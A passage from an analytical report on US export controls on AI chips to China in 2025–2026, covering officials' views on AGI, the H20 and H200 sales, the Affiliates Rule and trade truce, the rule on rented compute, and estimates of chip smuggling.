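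## What Trump administration officials said about AGI while loosening controls

Biden's officials gave their fullest accounts of AGI after they left office. Trump's officials talked about it while they were making decisions, so hindsight is less likely to have distorted what they said. But they were also defending those decisions, and some of their statements came after the policy they seem to explain.

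### David Sacks and the missing takeoff

David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, made the most detailed argument. On 9 August 2025, less than four weeks after Nvidia announced the return of the H20, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Doomers are people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. OpenAI had released GPT-5 that week, and enthusiasm for AGI was fading in the industry too. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had suggested early in the year that AGI was imminent, now called the term "not useful".

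Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the whole post. In it, Sacks argued that AI had not followed the predicted "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself and leave the others behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models were getting similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in areas such as coding or mathematics. He added that people still had to give the models their goals and check their work. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", though he allowed that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

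These observations are evidence against one part of the closing-window view, the theory that whoever leads at the crucial moment will stay ahead, but weaker evidence than Sacks suggested. The theory predicts a runaway leader only once AI can do most of the work of AI research, and few people claimed that the models of August 2025 could. Until then, one would expect similar scores whether the theory is right or wrong.

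The post gives even less reason to think that AGI is far away, since several closely matched companies could all reach it in the same year. The five leading companies Sacks had in mind were all American and could all buy the best chips, so their closeness doesn't show that a country with far less compute would keep up. An official could accept everything Sacks observed and still want to deny China chips, to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones.

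Sacks also expected open models, which anyone can download, to provide 80 to 90% of the capability of the best models at 10 to 20% of the cost. If most customers settle for that, having a slightly better model matters less than having the most users.

### Market share as the finish line

Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, said in September 2025 that "the metric" for winning the AI race "is market share," according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He suggested measuring it by the number of tokens each country's technology generates, though tokens are hard to count in China. He had also written on Twitter that the idea of AGI arriving soon had been disproven.

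Yet the same week, Krishnan told a conference that the United States could build "an insurmountable lead" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership*, 2025). He expected the lead to come from data centres, innovation and customers around the world, and compared AI's stage of development to the internet's in the 1990s.

Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), said in a 30 July interview that he wanted everyone in the world to use the American "stack", meaning American chips, cloud services, models and applications (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). He accused Biden's officials of being "manically obsessed with existential risk" and said that such risks deserved study but should not drive policy.

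Vice President JD Vance also wanted the world to build on American technology. At a White House AI summit in July, he warned that too much attention to the comparison with China could become "a crutch", according to the transcript Speak published as *Winning the AI Race*. That comparison is central to the closing-window view. In May, he had told an interviewer that new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them, according to City Journal. That is hard to reconcile with expecting AGI soon, although his remark was about the history of technology and was not quite a forecast.

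| Official | View of AGI in these remarks | Would the leader stay ahead? | What counts as winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks | "Overhyped"; no rapid takeoff so far | Not on the evidence of August 2025 | Strong competition among American companies |
| Krishnan | Near-term AGI disproven | Yes, through infrastructure and customers | Market share |
| Kratsios | No forecast | Only if policy maintains the lead | Everyone using the American stack |
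| Vance | Expected higher productivity more than replacement | Not automatically | A world built on American technology |
| Lutnick | No forecast | Yes, if the US stays a step ahead of Chinese chips | Chinese developers dependent on American technology |

Neither Kessler's testimony to Congress in June nor Trump's remarks about the H20 in August reveal what either man expected of AGI.

An official who measures the AI race by market share counts Nvidia's sale of an H20 to a Chinese company as a gain, while one who measures it by compute counts the sale as a loss. The two could disagree about the sale even if they had the same forecast for AGI.

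### Testing the American-stack argument

The case for selling chips to China has three parts. Developers write software for the chips they can buy, so those who start with Nvidia's will find it expensive to switch. Foreign sales help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. And a ban leaves the Chinese market to Huawei, giving it the revenue and demanding customers it needs to catch up.

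A good deal of evidence supports the claim about software. Nvidia's dominance in China before the first ban owed much to software that ran only on its chips, and Chinese companies rushed to order H20s in July 2025. But their preferences matter only if their government lets them choose. That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the word "addicted", which recalled the opium trade, angered Chinese officials, who soon directed developers not to buy H20s. A few weeks later, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips altogether.

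The United States would also find it awkward to use China's dependence on Nvidia as leverage. It could threaten to cut off sales, but doing so would give Huawei the Chinese market, which the policy was supposed to prevent.

The argument that chip sales to China fund Nvidia's research depends on supply. Dean Ball, who drafted the administration's AI strategy at OSTP, said soon after leaving, in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, that TSMC's capacity limited sales and that Nvidia would sell every chip TSMC could make for it for at least the next couple of years. If so, a chip made for China mostly replaces one made for another customer and adds little to what Nvidia can spend on research. The government also weakened its own argument by asking for 15% of the revenue, which, as Axios pointed out, took cash from the companies the sales were meant to strengthen.

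Krishnan relied most on the argument about Huawei. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had objected that American chips help China improve its models, which compete with American ones for the same market. Krishnan answered that selling the chips to China reduced Huawei's revenue and so slowed its progress.

Huawei's output in 2025 was probably too small for this to work yet. On the Institute for Progress's April estimate, its million or so Ascend 910Cs, each worth about half an H20 for running models, would together match

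1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500,000 H20s,

while Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million. Huawei could have sold every chip it made and met less than 40% of that demand, so Nvidia could have sold hundreds of thousands of H20s without costing Huawei a customer. The estimate is rough, and it applies to running models. In training, where arithmetic speed matters more, Huawei's chips compare better with the H20.

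Krishnan also undercut this argument when he reassured his audience about China. "We're not giving them these GPUs in enough quantity," he said, according to Broadband Breakfast. If the sales were too small to help Chinese AI much, they would also do little to hurt Huawei.

He may have been right that a ban helps Huawei in the longer run, as Sheehan had warned in 2022. Beijing seems to agree. It tells Chinese companies to go without better chips, presumably because it thinks buying them would hold back China's own industry.

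But Beijing's reaction is also the strongest objection to the American-stack argument. If China will replace American chips as soon as it can, and will order its companies to do so, selling them there cannot create lasting dependence. The United States would supply China with compute while Huawei makes too few chips, then lose the customers once Huawei makes enough. For someone who expects AGI before then, this is the worst time to sell. Someone who thinks in decades might still accept the sales if they delayed Huawei's growth, but would need evidence that they did.

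The argument is much stronger for countries other than China. Kratsios traced his interest in it to Trump's first term, when he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove Huawei's telecoms equipment and found that the West had no convenient package to offer instead. He now worried that governments would feed tax and health records into another country's models. This is a reason to make American technology easy to buy in Kenya or Brazil, which doesn't require selling chips to China. Selling Nvidia's chips there might even make competing with Huawei abroad harder, because Chinese companies that use them leave more of Huawei's chips for export.

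### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, nine days after Nvidia announced that H20 licences were coming. The plan promoted exports of the American AI stack to allies, but it also aimed to enforce the controls on AI chips more strictly, to deny adversaries "access to the most advanced chips", as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) put it. It also called for new measures to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. Kratsios said the administration was looking at components as well as finished machines, because American parts give the US government legal authority over machines that other countries build.

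To find smuggled chips, the plan directed the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). These features would let officials or sellers check which country a chip is in. Ball told Statecraft that the plan's description of this as "worth exploring" was sincere, but that he did not know what was technically feasible or whether it would create new security weaknesses. The proposal conflicted with the effort to win Chinese customers, because a buyer who fears tracking has a reason to choose Huawei. Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia that summer about possible tracking in the H20.

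Phenomenal World finds a contradiction between Lutnick's hope of addicting Chinese developers and the plan's aim of stopping adversaries from "using our innovations to their own ends". Ball's account removes the formal contradiction. He said the plan required the government to enforce whatever chip controls it had but did not specify what they should be, because BIS writes its own rules and this White House preferred to leave them to the Commerce Department.

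Officials also described a policy that could be consistent with both the plan and the sales, in which the United States would keep its best chips and sell China older ones under licence. Kratsios told CSIS that the "highest-end semiconductors" had to stay out of China and that H20 sales were "not a free-for-all". Vance said he did not want to give China "our very best stuff", and Krishnan said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reserved for American use.

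Kratsios came closest to giving a technical reason. Discussing Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, he said the government should worry about huge training runs and probably not about "small-scale sort of inference runs for some Chinese app". His argument resembles Leicht's defence of the H20 as a chip for deployment, which reasoning models had already weakened.

However, which chips count as "older" changes with each new generation. Ball thought selling some chips to China was a reasonable strategy if the government did it carefully. It would have to decide how much better than China's best chip an American chip could be, and how many China could buy, so that everyone knew roughly what share of TSMC's output was going there. The administration announced no such formula for the H20. Trump soon raised the possibility of selling a weakened Blackwell, and in December he approved sales of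 the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

Meanwhile, the officials who might have insisted on a firm limit had lost influence. In late May 2025, between the H20 ban and its reversal, Marco Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, whose staff had pressed for the controls under Biden. Much of the council's technology work moved to OSTP. Ball said this made his office stronger inside the White House but weaker against the departments, because it no longer had the council to back it. Lutnick and Jensen Huang of Nvidia therefore faced less organised opposition in July than they would have two years earlier.

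This makes disagreement among officials a better explanation than officials contradicting themselves. They agreed on a vague principle, that the best chips should stay in the United States, but those who wanted to sell chips had more influence over how it was applied. The policy could therefore loosen without anyone changing their mind about AGI.

### What sceptics' choices can show

Most of the officials who defended the sales either doubted that AGI was near or measured success in a way that didn't depend on when it arrived. The H20 reversal is therefore fair evidence that fear of losing a race to AGI did not govern American policy in the summer of 2025, but it is very little evidence of what a government that did have this fear would do.

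Invented numbers make the point more exactly. Suppose that sceptics about AGI would sell the H20 with a probability of 70%, and that nobody knows whether believers are firm, with a 5% chance of selling, or flexible, with a 50% chance. If sceptics certainly made the decision, the sale was 70% likely in either case, and observing it teaches nothing about believers. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a believer made it. The probability of a sale is then

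if believers are firm: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 5% = 50.5%

if believers are flexible: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%.

Someone who started at 50% would now put the chance that believers are flexible at only 56%. This evidence is far too weak to support citing the H20 as proof that Washington would bargain away chips just before AGI.

The policy may also have partly caused the officials' scepticism. Sacks published his argument after the administration had promised the licences, and an official who wants to sell chips for other reasons has a motive to believe the sales are harmless. If so, stronger signs of AGI might not have changed the decision.

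### "Super Intelligence" in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives, including Huang and Amodei, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The same day he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said, adding that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Taken literally, his words describe the winner-take-all race that Sacks had dismissed thirteen months earlier.

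The new name, "superintelligence", is weak evidence of a new belief. People in the industry normally use the term for AI that surpasses human ability, but Trump's order applied it to existing AI, as Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out. Trump said he chose "super" because it was the best and simplest word. The executives' commitments to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight were all voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

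Trump's advisers had not clearly moved towards expecting AGI. Sacks still held his White House post in January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism could make America lose the race. In August he accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026). Vance sounded warier than he had in 2025. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about some of its uses, which are different worries from losing a race. But Vance had told the July 2025 summit that the administration's decision maker was "of course, one man". If Trump now believes that there will be no second place, his chip decisions after September 2026 are better evidence of how a believer behaves than anything his sceptical advisers defended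 in 2025.

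## The autumn 2025 truce with China and the sale of the H200

In the autumn of 2025 the Trump administration imposed a new export restriction on Chinese companies, suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade truce, and then approved sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. In November 2026 it tightened the rules again, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping.

### The ownership rule

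On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. Previously, the list had not covered a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS named it too, so a listed firm could set up a new company and keep buying through it.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that separate stakes count together. Suppose that one listed firm owns 30% of a company that makes parts for chip factories, and another listed firm owns 20%. Neither has a majority, but

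30% + 20% = 50%,

so the rule covers the company as if it were on the list itself. The rule also works down a chain of owners. If a listed firm owns 60% of a holding company, the rule covers the holding company. If the holding company owns half of a factory, the rule covers the factory too, even though the listed firm's own share of it is only 60% × 50% = 30%.

The rule considered only ownership, so a listed firm with a 49% stake and most of the board seats would not have triggered it. A firm could also still put a business outside the rule by selling it outright, as Huawei sold Honor in 2020. The rule did not cover American companies, whoever owned them.

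The Treasury had long used the same test for its financial sanctions, so BIS could have adopted it years earlier. The rule was also less important for AI chips than for other goods, because since October 2023 any company headquartered in China had needed a licence for the best chips, whether or not it was on the Entity List. The Affiliates Rule would mainly have kept weaker chips, machine parts and ordinary American goods from the subsidiaries of listed firms. This target fits the technology-denial view best, since someone who cared only about the next few years of frontier AI would have had more urgent priorities.

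### The Busan truce

On 9 October China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, in addition to the licence requirements it had introduced in April. Some of the new controls covered goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths, much like the American foreign direct product rule.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November, 41 days after publishing it. China also suspended the ban it had imposed in December 2024 on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which was a response to Biden's expansion of the chip controls.

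Since then, the suspension's end date has followed the truce's. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments extended the truce to 10 January 2027. BIS then moved the end of the suspension to the same day. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives no national security or policy reason for the change.

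This is a clearer trade than the return of the H20, where officials gave conflicting accounts of what they had promised and when. Kessler, the head of BIS, had told Congress in June 2025 that BIS did not impose controls to gain leverage in trade talks, and this trade contradicts him, at least in practice. BIS may well have written the Affiliates Rule for security reasons, since the rule copied an established Treasury practice, but the White House was using it as leverage within weeks.

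The trade-bargaining view therefore explains the suspension well. The suspension is weaker evidence against the closing-window view, because the United States gave up very little control over frontier compute and got relief from a shortage that could have stopped factories. An official who expected AGI soon could have thought this a good trade, while one who wanted to hold back China's military-linked companies in general had more reason to object.

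### Blackwell stays off the table

Nvidia also wanted to sell China its Blackwell chips, then its most advanced. Trump had suggested in August that he might allow a weakened version. On his way to Busan, he said he expected to discuss Blackwell with Xi, but afterwards he said they hadn't discussed it. The administration never agreed to Nvidia's request, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

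The refusal is consistent with what Trump's advisers had said earlier in 2025, that the best chips should stay in the United States. Trump seems to see it as temporary. In November 2026 he told Fox News that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*). Nvidia had already moved on to a newer family, Rubin, by then, so he apparently wanted a longer delay than the reason he gave required.

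A delay of that length could suit someone who expects AGI before 2029, because China would get the chips only after the decisive years. But Trump attributed the delay to the chip's age and did not mention AGI. His reasoning is closer to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022. Technology denial explains the refusal to sell Blackwell equally well. Trade bargaining explains it less easily, since Blackwell was probably the most valuable chip Washington had to offer, although a negotiator might also save his best offer for a later round.

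### The H200 decision and its conditions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS formalized the decision in a rule published on 15 January 2026, which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express (2026) lists the conditions.

Exports were not allowed to reduce the production capacity available to American customers. This condition addresses the main economic objection to the H20 sales, that every chip sold to China would displace one for an American company. Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips to confirm their performance and security.

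BIS also capped shipments to China and Macau at 50% of the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If American customers bought 1 million of the chips, China could buy up to 500,000. The cap protects a two-to-one American lead in these chips, and American companies can also buy Blackwell and Rubin chips. But China's allowance grows with American purchases, however powerful the resulting Chinese clusters become.

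Finally, the government collected a 25% tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China, so the tariff was due when they entered. A tariff on imports probably avoids the constitutional doubts about the 15% payment for the H20, and the requirement to test the chips in the United States provides a reason for the detour.

Kessler repeated the American-stack argument, saying that selling the H200 under these conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". The official position had moved a long way since 2022, when BIS presented the same class of chip as a danger to national security.

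### How much stronger the H200 is

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of about 15,800. The table compares it with the H20, the B200 (one of the Blackwell chips that Washington withheld), and the limit above which BIS had required a licence since October 2023.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Multiple of the H20's TPP | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
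|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 1 | 4.0 |
| 2023 upper limit | 4,800 | 2.0 | none set |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 15 | 8.0 |

The H20's processing power is half the 2023 limit, and the H200's is more than three times the limit. By this measure, Washington took a much larger step in going from the H20 to the H200 (6.7 times) than it would in going from the H200 to the B200 (2.3 times).

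The two chips differ less when running a model for a single user. For each token, the H200 takes 14.6 milliseconds to read the weights of a 70-gigabyte model at 4,800 gigabytes per second, while the H20 takes 17.5. When a company serves hundreds of people at once, and in most training, arithmetic speed is the limit, and the H200's advantage approaches the full 6.7 times.

The defence of the H20 as a chip for deployment doesn't work for the H200, which is also good at training. An official who expected AGI soon would have had to rely on the cap, the American-stack argument or the superiority of Blackwell. Such an official could still have supported selling the H200, but would have needed much more confidence that a one-generation lead would be enough.

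No Chinese concession corresponds to the H200 sale as clearly as the rare-earth suspension corresponds to the US suspension of the Affiliates Rule. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the arrangement a licensing agreement that Washington and Beijing negotiated, but also credits months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. Beijing's behaviour in 2026 gives little sign that it had bargained hard for the chip.

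### Approvals and deliveries

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had applied to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 of them, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

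Measured by TPP, the approved chips have as much processing power as at least 879,000 H100s. The figure is a minimum because AMD's MI325X is somewhat stronger than Nvidia's H200. This is about four and a half times the processing power of all the H20s Chinese companies had ordered by April 2025, and more than 17 times what the diffusion framework would have allowed a friendly middle-tier country under ordinary licences over three years.

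Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) gives the approvals for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they account for

272,000 ÷ 879,000 ≈ 31%.

Chris McGuire, who had helped to write the 2022 rule, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that it was following the January rule, which adds its own security requirements. The approvals are hard to explain as technology denial. A traditional defence official might accept some sales to China, but would probably refuse buyers that his own government had linked to the Chinese army. BIS did, however, limit the approvals to about a quarter of what the companies asked for.

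Few of these chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200, but suppliers had delivered none. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. The licence records list several large orders, including 75,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba, as approved but "not shipped" (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*).

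The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the government had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls.

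Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Hopper is the generation that includes the H200, and Nvidia did not say how much of the money came from that chip. If it all did, at an assumed price of $25,000 each, the sales came to

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have cost about $15 billion at that price, so most of them can't have been part of the quarter's sales. The $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue. At 25%, the government's share would have been at most around $600 million for the quarter, and it is hard to believe that Washington changed its policy for that amount.

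On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that he did not "anticipate any change", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. Huang, who had resigned on 12 November, returned as chief executive on 23 November. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Trump supported his return but said that Nvidia should keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

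Beijing's restrictions are a problem for Kessler's argument, because Washington offered Chinese developers a strong American chip and Beijing kept most of the supply out. The restrictions also fit Rendall and colleagues' observation that China does not yet appear determined to race for AGI. A government that expected the next few years of compute to be decisive would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in a warehouse. But Beijing may have felt able to refuse them partly because Chinese companies could rent better ones abroad.

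### Rented chips and the November 2026 rule

Since October 2023, American rules had stopped companies with Chinese headquarters from buying the best chips anywhere in the world, but had not clearly stopped them from renting them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, and companies built data centres there to sell computing power to customers in China.

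The rule that BIS released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence when a data centre anywhere in the world provides a company with Chinese headquarters, or a Chinese parent, with more than 12 million TPP. That is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s or H200s.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the diffusion framework, a cluster of 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS had set for the most dangerous models. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for small projects without a licence, but not enough to train a leading model. Splitting the work between sites doesn't avoid the limit, because it applies to linked data centres together.

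The rule also covers chips already installed. The operator of a data centre in Malaysia, for example, must get permission before it starts to serve a large Chinese customer, according to the National Law Review. Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users (The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026)). BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted sales to companies with American headquarters if the exporter reports them. The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

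This decision is among those that best fit the closing-window view, judging by its target. It restricts rented compute at a scale that matters for training but does not cover recommender systems, which have little to do with AGI. Technology denial also predicts this restriction, because a Chinese military contractor can rent chips too.

The rule's timing fits the closing-window view badly. BIS asked the public for ideas about rented chips in October 2023 and took 37 months to act on them. Some of the delay had a legal cause. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not exporting, and it had supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale. BIS eventually acted although the bill had not become law, and it now says its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along. If so, it left a major part of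 that rule unenforced for three years. Otherwise, the administration could still have pressed Congress much harder.

### Who wanted the new rule

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies do not usually announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale took the phrase as a sign that the departments had disagreed about issuing this one.

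The week before, Bessent had publicly blamed the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict suspected Chinese fronts, above all Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were investigating over the diversion of Nvidia chips. But in July 2025 he had called the H20 ban a "negotiating chip". He may have come to take the controls more seriously, or he may always have been willing to trade some of them while wanting the rest to work. The National Security Council's role was also a change, because Rubio's reorganisation in May 2025 had left its staff with much less influence over technology.

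Scandal and domestic politics would explain the date more simply. The rule came within days of Huang's resignation, amid intense publicity about smuggled chips, and two weeks after the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster noted that observers expected Congress to examine the administration's record on such matters closely. The White House therefore had good reason to show that it was acting. This explanation does not depend on a new belief about AGI, although Trump had described a winner-take-all race in September.

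### Three days before Shenzhen

Trump landed in Shenzhen two days after BIS released the rule and met Xi there on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. China's commerce ministry had already said that the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and had threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). An administration that treated every chip control as something to trade would more likely have held the rule back and offered to drop it at the meeting. In this respect, the administration's conduct resembled Biden's before the Woodside summit in 2023.

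The resemblance is incomplete, because Trump may not have chosen the date. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, who thinks divisions within the administration produced the new curbs and that Beijing sees Trump himself as its best hope of stopping them. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Bessent said the two men had a "robust discussion" of trade and AI and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

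Beijing chose not to retaliate at once. On 24 November, three days before the pause in its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to end, it extended the pause until 27 January 2027 (The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026)). The suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of China's rare-earth controls both run out on 10 January. Trump and Xi expected to meet before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China will have strong reason to ask for concessions on the rule on rented chips in return for an extension. If Washington agreed, it would be trading away control over large-scale compute, which it did not do when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025.

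## Enforcement against chip smuggling, 2022 to 2025

A government that expected compute over the next few years to decide a race for AGI would have had good reason to hire enough agents and inspectors to catch chip smugglers. By one estimate, smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. The BIS enforcement unit had 247 positions that year, and its staff also had to police every other product on the control list.

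### How chips disappear

Nvidia's chips usually change hands several times before they are used. A manufacturer such as Supermicro or Dell builds them into servers, which a distributor or cloud company then buys. Each seller checks its own customer but may not know who buys from that customer. A smuggler can therefore register a shell company in Malaysia, order servers in its name and send them on to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises what Chinese dealers have told journalists. Most said they worked with several distributors, used shell companies overseas, and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

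A more ambitious smuggler sets up a real cloud company, buys far more chips and diverts only some of them. An inspector who visits its data centre will find working servers. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen cited a report that smugglers expecting an inspection had used a cruder method, putting copies of the serial numbers from servers already in China on other machines. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that people underestimate evasion partly because they overlook how smugglers combine such methods.

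Many Chinese companies did not need to smuggle chips because they could rent them abroad. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. Companies and analysts generally regarded such rentals as legal until BIS restricted them in November 2026, so a Chinese model running on a banned chip was not necessarily evidence of a crime before then. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express, which suggests that Chinese companies had relied heavily on renting.

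### Estimates of the total

CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would get only hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand, but expected larger operations later. In 2025, CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year, though the share could range from 1% to 40%.

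The researchers simulated smuggling through shell companies and through cloud companies. Where possible, they based their ranges for the number of firms and order sizes on known cases, and they ran the model many times with different random values. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but the researchers warned that these were probably unreliable.

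Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had moved chips with the processing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute but only about 3% of the world's.

Epoch combined two methods. One estimates how many chips dealers in China sell. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with about 82% of smuggled chips passing through dealers. The midpoints of these ranges, taken on a ratio scale, are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives

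75 × 1,560 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 143,000 chips.

This is close to CNAS's median because Epoch took these ranges from CNAS. The result ranges from below 10,000 with both low figures to above 2 million with both high figures.

Epoch's other method starts from indictments and news investigations. These cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of the total. No court has yet ruled on either. Epoch then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and investigators have detected about a quarter of all smuggling, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

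Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk extended CNAS's estimate and arrived at 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same period. The three estimates are fairly close, but they share assumptions and rely on many of the same news reports, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Evidence from shorter periods also suggests a large trade. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times found that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, including the B200, into China in the three months after the April 2025 controls. But outsiders can document very little of this trade at the level of individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million.

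### Traces of Blackwell in published models

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, published a method for checking AI models for signs that banned chips were used to make them. Developers fill a model with random numbers before training, and training changes these numbers but leaves traces of them. The software splits the work of generating the numbers among the chip's processor cores, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on how many cores the chip has. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, have 132 cores, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152.

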